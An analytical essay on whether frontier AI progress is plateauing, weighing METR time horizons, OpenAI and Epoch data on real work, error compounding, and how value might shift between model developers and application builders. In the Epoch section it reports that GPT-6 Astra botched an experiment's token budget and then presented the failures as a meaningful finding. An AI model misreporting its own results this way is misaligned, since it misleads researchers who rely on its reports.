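djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. As evidence about a plateau this has an advantage over benchmarks, because a list of unsolved problems has no ceiling that models were already close to. It is also evidence about the field where answers are easiest to check, and partly about models that customers can't buy.

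Even people who follow the trend closely have had trouble keeping up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March she thought it would be over 100 hours. The working-week horizon from November is about 40 hours, near the 80th percentile of her first forecast and well below her second, though again the tasks have changed. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast hasn't appeared yet either, but that forecast covers another year.

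### How long the record has stood still

A forecast of eighteen months can be compared with how long past records lasted. Each model in the table is the first in METR's data with at least twice the horizon of the one above it. The first two horizons were measured on the original tasks and the rest on the newer ones.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Wait for the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
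| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 22 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 12 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11 minutes | 15 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes | 6 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.5 months |

On this measure, only the gap after GPT-3 lasted eighteen months, and it may partly reflect missing data, because METR has no measurements for models released during it. The gaps since mid-2024 have been much shorter. More developers now compete at the frontier, and each releases models more often.

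The plateau predictions of November 2024, August 2025 and February 2026 all failed largely because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning kept improving models, so the failures are not three separate pieces of evidence against a plateau. If those methods stop working, their past success will not prevent a plateau. The record also does not show whether another method is ready to replace them, because developers do not publish what they are working on.

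Suppose the horizon has been following a logistic S-curve whose early doubling time was 3.6 months. An exponential with that doubling time would double five times in eighteen months. For the S-curve to double only once in that period, it would already have to be about 48% of the way to its ceiling, almost exactly at its inflection point. Growth would then have slowed noticeably by now, with the horizon rising about 2.5-fold over the past seven months instead of fourfold. METR's intervals are wide enough to hide some of that slowdown, but the index doesn't show one either.

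If progress began to level off smoothly only now, the horizon would therefore still double more than once by May 2028. A sudden stop, caused for example by a chip shortage or a ban on large training runs, could limit it to one doubling, but we couldn't predict such a stop from past scores.

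## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

In November 2026, the best models could finish tasks in METR's tests that take a person about a working week. But OpenAI's internal records showed that agents working unaided at the company failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

A gap like this is not by itself a plateau. If models could always handle jobs a tenth as long at work as on tests, their usefulness at work would still grow as fast as their test results. The gap would have to keep widening for a business to see a plateau that didn't show up on benchmarks, so the rate of improvement at work matters more here than the level.

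### METR's tests of judgement

METR's 20 November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models' abilities that are relevant to AI research. It added longer tasks and tasks that require judgement. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses what to study next. A test that includes only easily checked tasks therefore measures models on the work that developers can most easily train them to do.

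Models did badly on the tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America reports that they failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evaluation designs have improved, though. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal says the same update showed that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, so the accounts differ on whether the best models pass. By either account the models are still weak at this work, but their improvement over the year is evidence against a standstill. Nobody can convert those verbal grades into a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

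Measurement is getting harder, partly because people have to grade open-ended work. Results also depend more on the analysis as tests run out of tasks that are hard for the models. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Errors of this size matter when comparing closely matched models, but they are far too small to explain the difference between a working week and a few hours.

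METR's original 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gives some reason to expect a steady gap between performance on tests and on real work. Models succeeded less often at "messier" tasks, such as those with poor feedback or changing conditions, but improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks. That result predates most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, which may have helped more with tidy tasks.

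### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has more direct evidence, from tasks its researchers gave to coding agents. The estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose sharply between March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The first two columns of figures below are OpenAI's. The last two come from drawing a logistic curve like METR's through those figures, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

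| | Success, 2–4 hour tasks | Success, 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is only a little slower than METR's trend, which doubles every 131 days. The 80% horizon hardly changed over the same seven months.

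Both can be true because success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. In March, it fell by nearly half from the shorter band to the longer one, but in October it fell by only about a quarter. Agents got much better at long tasks, and task length now predicts their success less well. Success still depends a good deal on the kind of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models.

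The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% ones because they extend the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter band. If October's success rate for the longer tasks had been 36% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 13 minutes, the same as in March. At 34%, it would have been 20 minutes. The 50% horizon would have changed by only about three minutes either way.

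OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. This could hide progress. Suppose agents improve from 60% to 70% on easy tasks and from 20% to 30% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks grows from a fifth to a half because researchers trust the agents more. Overall success falls from 52% to 50%, even though agents improved on both kinds of task. The change could also exaggerate progress, if researchers learned which tasks agents could not do and stopped assigning them.

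Counting only unaided success leaves out a lot of useful work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, when 35% of such tasks succeeded unaided, then more than 70% succeeded with or without help. This is only a rough estimate because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

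The researchers clearly value the agents. Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Some of that spending reflects a move to more expensive models, and staff at an AI company are unusually keen on AI, but their willingness to give up colleagues suggests they still find the agents useful.

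### Naam's comparison

Naam concludes from the OpenAI data, and similar data from Google, that the famous charts of AI progress are wrong. He calculates that METR's method would suggest time horizons, at an 80% success rate, that are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The horizons in the numerator are Naam's estimates, not METR's measurements. He converted a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon METR would be expected to find, then divided that horizon by the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside the company. The ratios of 33 and 41 are "model-matched", meaning the score belongs to the model the company was using.

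Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, based on an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier as a whole on 1 September. Dividing that horizon by the ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, so his reading of the OpenAI data looks reasonable. The smaller ratios, 33 and 41, are fairer because they use matched models. If the same internal figures lie behind them, those models had converted horizons of a little over six hours, and the larger ratios are about four times as high only because they use a stronger model on one side of the comparison.

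One of three objections Naam says he has received is that the index may not be the best measure to start from. The conversion does add error, especially beyond the range in which METR has tested models directly. But the gap is also wide when measured directly. METR found an 80% horizon of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, although this compares one company's model with another company's work.

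Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate the frontier. Naam has little Anthropic data to test this, and he criticises the company for the redactions in METR's November report. Even if Anthropic is far ahead, that doesn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than their index scores suggest.

The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Every task in a good benchmark has a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't there or use data it cannot reach. This greatly affects the 80% horizon, because if a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds on only 80% of them all. Suppose a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible. Success on the rest would have been 51% and 39% in October, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes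 to 26. If a fifth were impossible, it would rise to 44 minutes. The objection could therefore account for a factor of two or three, which is far less than 33.

A difference in how the two sides measure human time could account for more of the gap. METR's professionals usually start a task without knowing the surrounding code. For the 2025 paper, METR gave contractors a few problems from its own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. OpenAI's bands are based on estimates of human effort. If those estimates assume an employee who knows the project, a job OpenAI counts as two hours might take 10 to 36 hours as METR measures it. That alone would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. The sample was small, and nobody has made the same comparison at OpenAI, but this seems the strongest reason to doubt that the figures behind the ratios are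 comparable.

Naam is right that customers shouldn't read METR's horizon as the length of job they can hand over without checking. His claim that the gap is growing every month matters more to the question of a plateau, because a constant difference in how people estimate time wouldn't make the gap grow. The OpenAI data support this claim at 80% success, with the weakness already described, but mostly don't at 50%, where the internal horizon has been growing nearly as fast as METR's trend since 2023.

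### Epoch's staff tasks

Epoch AI, which produces the index, has also tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the results against the standards it applies to people. If a model met every requirement for a task, Epoch could safely automate that task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

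The work was not good enough to use without revision. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have been worse off than one without it, and finding the mistake takes someone who understands the experiment. A score of 65% also doesn't necessarily mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they still miss may be the hardest.

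The average misses some progress because of how Epoch chooses tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that models master, its average can stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

Three weeks later, Hong (2026) described the next round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie at the top of the index.

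If the two rounds are comparable, test gains carried over to real work for one supplier but not for the other. Fable's index score rose by 10 points from version 5.1 to 5.2, and its score on Epoch's work rose by 17 percentage points. OpenAI's model also gained several points on the index between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but its score on the work did not change. A company that used only OpenAI's models for this sort of work could reasonably have concluded that progress had stopped, even though switching suppliers would have brought a large improvement. One research group's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result suggests that the whole frontier shouldn't be judged by one supplier.

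### From single answers to whole jobs

Models can still get very easy questions wrong, and an occasional mistake matters more in a long job than in a single reply. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They grouped the prompts into sets of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

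The drop is about as large as scattered errors would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four answers right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. If its errors all fell in the same few families, it would get all four right in nearly 97% of families. The best models also got at least one answer right in every family. An application builder therefore can't simply list the kinds of questions a model gets wrong and send those to a person, because the model usually gets similar questions right.

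This happens less often in ordinary use than on the exam, because the exam's designers looked for easy questions that models fail. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter less for reviewing contracts than for inspecting photographs of a damaged car. But models also varied widely in consistency. The gap between getting a family of questions right at least once and getting it right every time was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least. A builder that chose a cheaper model after a few good demonstrations could find it much less reliable than expected.

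In a product that works through many steps, the chances of success multiply. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and fatal, then

P(whole job succeeds) = pⁿ

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Suppose the contract reviewer has to find 20 clauses and compare each with the firm's standard wording. If it handles each clause correctly 95% of the time, it gets the whole contract right about 36% of the time. At 99% per clause, it gets the whole contract right about 82% of the time. The number of contracts that need no correction would more than double, but the score on a benchmark of single clauses would rise by only four points near the top of the scale, which someone might well call a plateau.

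Peak ability matters most when one success is enough and a computer can recognise it. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one, and a proof checker can discard the failed attempts. This helps explain how models can solve famous problems in mathematics and still fail at office work. The law firm has to send its client a single contract review, so it can't rely on one of 300 attempts being right.

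Real errors are rarely independent. If the same badly drafted contracts cause most of the mistakes, more of the other contracts will have none, and the 36% estimate is too low. Errors can also be corrected. If the scaffold caught every mistake and let the model try that clause once more, a 95% success rate per clause would become 99.75%, and the whole contract would be right 95% of the time. If it caught only half the mistakes, the whole contract would be right 59% of the time. Better checking can therefore make a product much more reliable without any change to the model, as long as mistakes are easy to detect.

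### The plateau that customers might see

These results don't support the claim that the best public models have plateaued, or that their usefulness has plateaued across the board. OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, and the best score on Epoch's staff work rose between October and November.

They give some support to a narrower plateau, in the length of job that a customer can expect a model to do well unaided four times out of five. At the pace implied by OpenAI's two bands, that length would double in about 19 months, which just fits the limit proposed earlier for a plateau. But changing a single success rate by one percentage point could put the growth behind that estimate anywhere from zero to 60% over the seven months. METR's own 80% horizons grew more than fivefold between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced eight months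 later. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing success rates for shorter tasks on a fixed mix of work.

For a customer that checks an agent's results, the benefit of those seven months of progress depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes an employee three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the employee starts from scratch whenever the attempt fails. Using the agent saves an average of 11 minutes per task at March's success rate of 23%, and 53 minutes at October's 46%. If checking took an hour and a half, using the agent in October would still have taken longer on average than leaving the task to the employee.

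## How a plateau could shift value to application builders

An application builder that adapts its product to one model risks losing that work when a better model arrives. This risk is one reason some people expect builders to gain from a plateau. They argue that while models improve quickly, customers mostly pay for the model, and whatever a builder adds soon goes out of date. If models stopped improving, those additions would last long enough to earn money, and customers would have to compare products on something other than the underlying model.

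### The case from investors and builders

The venture capital firm Balderton made this argument in an undated post, probably from spring 2025, since it treats GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's Agents SDK as recent. Until then, in its view, "the model has been the product", and the first companies to market won. It cites Adept and Jasper as startups that suffered. Adept raised more than $400 million to train a model that could operate a computer, but general-purpose models then proved good at this. Jasper, a copywriting tool, reached about $100 million in yearly revenue and quickly lost it.

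Because pretraining was slowing, Balderton expected the best models to stay about the same for more than a few months, for the first time in about three years. It called this stability "gold for startups" because they could plan ahead and build tools and tests without fearing that a new model would suddenly make them outdated.

Voss, a developer who co-founded the software company npm, argued in *2026 is the year of fine-tuned small models* (October 2025) that builders had been stuck with expensive frontier models because their competitors would switch to each new one immediately. Spending millions on a fine-tuned model made no sense if the next release would beat it within months. Once new releases brought little improvement, builders could train small models on their own data, which would set their products apart and cost less to run.

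Some of these people would profit if they were right. Balderton invests in startups, and The AI Frontier's writers build AI applications. In *Looking ahead in AI*, from about September 2025, they also expected innovation to move to applications as models slowed, but admitted that "we really don't know where models are going to go".

The slowdown they described didn't last. The longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 38 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out the month after Voss's bet. Voss's forecast of what companies would do has held up better than the reason for it. Many companies moved work to smaller, cheaper models in 2026, but frontier models kept improving.

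### How long an adaptation lasts

Some of a builder's work is specific to one model. For the contract reviewer described earlier, this includes instructions worded to suit that model, checks for its usual mistakes, and any fine-tuning, which the builder would have to repeat on a new model. Other work carries over, such as the links to the law firm's document system and the test contracts used to check whether a change has helped.

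The legal software suppliers Harvey and Legora, for example, both recently rebuilt their contract review after Claude Opus 4.5 made more autonomous agents practical, according to *2026* (2026), a market report from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

Suppose that adapting the reviewer to a model costs $1 million and then earns $100,000 a month. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the builder discounts it at 1% a month. Rivals may also copy the work and reduce the monthly earnings by a fraction g each month. The earnings over n months are then worth

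PV = $100,000 × [1 − ((1 − g)/1.01)ⁿ] / (0.01 + g)

| What happens to the adaptation | Value of the earnings | Result after the $1 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| A new model makes it obsolete after 4 months | $390,000 | −$610,000 |
| It lasts 18 months with steady earnings | $1.64 million | +$640,000 |
| It lasts 18 months, earnings shrink 5% a month | $1.11 million | +$110,000 |
| It lasts 18 months, earnings shrink 10% a month | $800,000 | −$200,000 |
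| It lasts forever, earnings shrink 10% a month | $910,000 | −$90,000 |

With steady earnings, the builder recovers its money in the eleventh month. A large model improvement could realistically disrupt those earnings after four months. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, puts the median gap between large improvements in the best available model at about 3.5 months. In another post, Tunguz (2026) finds that the average frontier model keeps its lead for 41 days.

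Work built on a model can still have value after that model loses the lead. Suppose each month brings a chance h that a new model makes the adaptation obsolete, and earnings are steady until then. The expected value is $100,000/(0.01 + h), which covers the cost as long as h is no more than 9%. A 9% monthly chance adds up to about 28% over 3.5 months, so a builder who expects fewer than about one in four large releases to make its work obsolete can invest without waiting for a plateau. Only builders whose work is easiest for a better model to replace need a plateau.

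A plateau also gives rivals more time to copy. If copying cuts a builder's earnings by 10% a month, the builder loses money even if no better model ever arrives. The builder breaks even over eighteen months only if the monthly decline stays below about 6.5%. Jasper may be an example. Balderton says it struggled to differentiate itself and faced competitors who kept cutting prices. Its revenue peaked in 2022 and 2023, so much of the decline probably happened in the fifteen months after GPT-4, when the best public models hardly improved.

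Fine-tuning is becoming much cheaper, as Voss observes, and this also makes a plateau less important. Suppose a new model arrives every four months and the builder can redo its adaptation for $50,000 each time because it has kept its data and tests. Over eighteen months, the four repeats cost about $180,000 in present value, leaving a gain of about $460,000. The builder comes out ahead as long as each repeat costs less than about $175,000.

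### What adapting a fixed model can add

In the controlled study of GLM-5.1 that Benaich cites, a better scaffold alone cut failures on coding tasks by 27%. This gives some idea of how much a builder can improve results without changing the model.

Epoch AI's formula allows a rough comparison between the better scaffold's gain and progress in the models themselves. To make the same gain, a model would need about 2.5 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index if the benchmark were as steep as ARC-AGI, or about 7 if it were as shallow as WeirdML. The highest score on the index has been rising by about 1.6 points a month, so the better scaffold was worth roughly seven weeks to four months of frontier progress.

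A rival that skipped this work and switched to each new model would catch up in that time. During a plateau, it would have to build a better scaffold of its own. This comparison assumes the builder stays on the old model. If the builder also switches, and its scaffold helps the new model as much, it keeps its lead even without a plateau. Whether the gain carries over probably depends on the model, because METR found some models more sensitive to the scaffold than others.

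Fine-tuning an open-weight model lets a builder change the model as well. The builder of the contract reviewer might start with a record of every clause the product has handled and what the lawyers did with its suggestions. The builder sets some contracts aside as a test and trains the model on the rest to produce the lawyers' corrected versions. If the trained model does as well as a frontier model on the test contracts, the builder can send it the routine clauses and keep the frontier model for the difficult ones.

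The savings can be large. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, Tunguz found that the six models carrying about 80% of the traffic cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, against $20 for Claude Fable 5. If a model at the lower price handled 90% of the tokens and Fable the rest, the average would be $2.45, or 88% less than using Fable for everything. Choosing which 10% to send to Fable is difficult, because models' mistakes on easy questions tend to be scattered rather than confined to recognisable kinds.

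Some companies already work this way. Voss's favourite example is Cursor, a coding product that uses small fine-tuned models for different parts of a user's session. He also names Airbnb. Tunguz reports that more of the startups he invests in now default to smaller, fine-tuned or open models.

Specialised models have also found customers quickly. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, describes Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that is designed for particular business uses and uses few tokens. Within a month of its release, 1% of the businesses in his data had adopted it. Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bill payments and so can see what American businesses spend on AI.

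### Cheaper models and cheaper tokens

A plateau would give open-weight developers a fixed target. If they caught up after six months, as in the earlier example, builders could run their own copy of a model as good as any on the market for the next twelve. They could fine-tune it freely and choose among companies to host it, and its developer couldn't withdraw it the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5.

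The gap between open-weight and frontier models narrowed in early 2026 even without a plateau. Tunguz calculates that the best open-weight model averaged 48% of the frontier's score on one widely used index in the thirteen weeks from early November 2025, and 71% in the thirteen weeks to late May 2026.

Use of these models then grew quickly on services where developers can easily switch models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31% in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows their share on a similar service rising from 11% in April to 29% in June. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that it was 56% by August.

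Their share of the money is much smaller.

| Source | Period | Open-weight share of use | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 73–78% | Just over 25% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Menlo Ventures | 2026 | 19% | 4% |

The OpenRouter figures imply that a token from a closed model costs users roughly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. They also come from developers who chose a service built for comparing models. Menlo Ventures' estimate covers a wider range of businesses and is far lower, though Menlo has some interest in that result because it is an investor in Anthropic. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), only 6.4% of the tracked businesses that spend on AI use the platforms that offer open models.

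The growth in cheap models has helped bring down average prices. Ramp found that businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March and $0.68 in early September, a fall of 41%. On OpenRouter, the average fell 84% between early January and late November.

A 41% cut in model fees could greatly increase a builder's profit. Suppose a builder spends $40 of every $100 in revenue on model fees and $40 on other costs, leaving $20 in profit. The cut lowers the fees to $23.60 and raises the profit to $36.40. But the builder's rivals get the same cut. If competition forces everyone to pass on all of it, the price falls to $83.60 and the profit returns to $20, so customers get the whole benefit.

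A builder's bill also falls less than the average price suggests. The average falls partly because customers switch to cheaper models, which doesn't lower the bill of a builder that keeps the same model. Agents also use far more tokens than people do. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter used 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. At early November's prices of 12 cents per million tokens for agents and 41 cents for people, the agent's request cost about seven times as much.

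The period after GPT-4 is better evidence of how a plateau would affect prices, because customers could buy roughly the same ability throughout. OpenAI's price for input tokens fell by more than 80% in fourteen months. Rivals had caught up with GPT-4 by then, and companies struggle to charge a premium for something their rivals also sell. Prices can fall without a plateau, as they have in 2026, but a plateau would lower the prices of the best models as well as the second best.

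### Overshooting

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, offered a theory of when buyers stop paying for better performance. A market leader keeps improving its product for its most demanding customers, who pay the most. Eventually the product does more than ordinary customers can use, which he called overshooting. Those customers then choose on price, convenience or something else, and simpler and cheaper products can attract them.

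The theory also predicts that customers will pay well for whatever part of a product still limits what they can do with it. Once that part is good enough, its suppliers compete on price, and the profit moves to a part that is not yet good enough. If any of several models can read a contract well, the law firm will choose its software by how well the builder has made it follow the firm's rules, use its past contracts and work with its document system.

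Application builders would also have more power over their suppliers. Vercel's May 2026 *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume products already used more than 30 models on average and that customers of open models were not loyal to any one laboratory.

Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* compares AI with the American steel industry, Christensen's best-known case. Mini-mills, which make steel cheaply from scrap, began with low-grade products such as rebar, the bars that reinforce concrete. They then moved up to better steel, and one of them, Nucor, became the country's largest steelmaker. The winner was a cheaper steelmaker, which corresponds to an open-weight developer such as DeepSeek. Application builders correspond to the construction firms that buy the steel. Cheap steel helped all of those firms, so it gave none an advantage over the others.

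A plateau also differs from overshooting, because models could stop improving before they are good enough. An AI contract reviewer that handles 95% of clauses correctly makes a mistake in most twenty-clause contracts, and many law firms would pay for a more accurate one. For now, they can wait for a better model. In a plateau, the improvement would have to come from the application builder's checks, data and fine-tuning, and builders could charge for it.

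Builders could therefore gain whether models stall above or below what customers need. They would compete on convenience and fit if models were already good enough, but otherwise they would have to make an unreliable model reliable, which is harder to do and harder for rivals to copy. Balderton similarly argues that competitors can easily copy a builder's prompts but not its way of measuring whether the product works.

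Current spending suggests that models are still what limits customers. Menlo Ventures estimates that the frontier laboratories' share of business spending on AI in use rose from 50% to 69% in a year of rapid progress. Builders grew that year too, with coding products from companies other than the laboratories growing 2.9-fold to $10 billion, though the laboratories' own coding agents grew much faster. A plateau would give builders more time with each product, but it would also end the model improvements that have been creating new products for them to sell.

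### Whether buyers already think models are good enough

In August 2026, several reports suggested that businesses had stopped wanting the best model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that Fable made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic over about a month, and 11.4% of their spending there. OpenAI's top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable's share of spending was still about 11% two months after launch.

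Miles Clements of the venture firm Accel said, "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier" (Landymore, 2026, *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*). Accel has invested $1 billion in Anthropic, so his remark runs against at least one of the firm's interests.

But Fable 5 had unusual problems. The US government restricted its rollout for about three weeks in June, and *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) also mentions government rules on data retention. Fable's share of spending also differs by platform. Vercel reports that 13.2% of all July spending on its service went to Fable and 65.1% went to Anthropic as a whole. Fable therefore made up about 20% of spending on Anthropic's models there, nearly twice Ramp's figure.

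The larger problem is that customers who moved from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 got a better deal without necessarily giving up any ability. Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July, and businesses were soon spending more on it than on Fable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run and better at many tasks, and the model took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

Ramp's September data look more like a real shift to cheaper models. The combined token share of Opus, Fable and Sol fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, though that was still higher than at the start of July. Ramp had also heard from businesses that made a cheaper model the default for all staff.

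Frontier models took 69.5% of business spending on models in October, up from 67.7% the month before, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. That points slightly against The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*, published the same month. Businesses would not spend more than two-thirds of this money on the most expensive models if they thought cheaper ones were good enough for everything. The pattern fits businesses that use cheap models for bulk work and pay for the best ones for difficult work.

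Selland (2026) tested the idea in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* using about six weeks of OpenRouter data. About 80% of tokens went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens. Output prices account for more of the cost, and only 57% of tokens went to models priced below $1 per million output tokens.

He also found that such data can easily mislead. Traffic to models priced at $5 or more fell 34% while the whole market grew 68%, but the entire decline came from one vendor's price cut for a single model, which moved that model's traffic into a cheaper band. With that price held constant, the expensive models' traffic rose by 2%. Most of the growth in cheap models had come from the middle of the price range. He concluded that the question was still open, because the data show which models people choose, not which they need. He returned to the subject in November in the Christensen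 Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?*, so both posts are one person's work on the same data source.

Tunguz is more confident that most users already have good enough models. He calculates that OpenRouter's most popular models offer 77% of the frontier's performance for 2.5% of Fable's price. But one of his footnotes contains evidence that users' needs aren't fixed. In May, the models people used scored about 16% below the best model on OpenRouter's list of popular models. By August the gap was about 10%, although the frontier had been rising quickly. If last year's models had been good enough, users could have kept them and let the gap grow. Instead they moved to better models as these became cheap, so they valued the improvement, though we can't tell how much they would have paid for it.

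Earlier judgements of this kind are a reason for caution. Balderton wrote in 2025 that for quick, simple tasks "we've saturated intelligence", and that builders should concentrate on applications of existing models. It may have been right about those tasks, but people now use models for different ones. Agents that work through long jobs hardly existed as a market when Balderton wrote, and they now account for about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Similarly, GPT-4 could have seemed good enough to someone who wanted help drafting emails, even though it failed at most software tasks that take a person more than a few minutes.

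During a plateau, new models would stop opening up new kinds of work, so a model judged good enough for a job would stay good enough for longer. Each existing job could then move to a cheaper model once one could do it. Customer support might move early. Its share of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks fast, cheap models suit it well. Engineering teams still account for 72% of that spending. Software architecture and security design, which Tunguz names as the clearest cases for paying for the best model, would probably be among the last to move.

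## Why model developers and established firms might keep the value

During a plateau, a model developer that could no longer win customers by training a better model would have more reason to sell finished products that compete with those of the application builders it supplies. Stable models would also give rivals, customers and established software companies more time to copy what a builder has made.

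When value moves to applications, a supplier of the underlying technology can still end up with it. In *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?*, Bersin, an analyst who sells an AI product for personnel departments, compares today's models to the relational databases of the 1990s. Database makers competed on features until it hardly mattered which database a company used, and buyers then concentrated on applications. Bersin expects a similar shift with models. But Oracle, one of the database makers, went on to buy some of the largest application companies, including PeopleSoft in 2005 and Siebel in 2006.

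### Developers as competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic already sell applications built on their models, without waiting for a plateau. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes software, in February 2025, and OpenAI has a competing product, Codex. For general office work, they sell ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial firms in July 2025. Tunguz reports that OpenAI has its own sales teams and engineers for the health industry, and that Anthropic has sales staff for healthcare, insurance and the federal government.

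In late January 2026 Anthropic released 11 plugins for Cowork, including one that reviews contracts, sorts non-disclosure agreements and checks compliance. Within days, software, financial services and asset management companies lost about $285 billion in market value. Shares in Thomson Reuters fell by as much as 18% and in LegalZoom by nearly 20%, according to *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over* (Monasterio, 2026). Monasterio runs Kalepa, an insurance AI company, so he has an interest in which AI companies investors expect to survive.

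Falling share prices reflect investors' fears, which may not match what customers did. The plugins themselves are better evidence about a plateau, because they give an existing model instructions and connections to other software. A developer could therefore keep releasing them for years without a better model.

A rough calculation shows how a plateau would affect a developer's motives. The builder in the earlier example spends $40 of every $100 in revenue on model fees and $40 on other costs, leaving $20 in profit. PitchBook (2026) estimates that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, a developer spends $22.40 to supply tokens it sells for $40. The table assumes that a developer selling the same product as the builder would also spend $40 on other costs.

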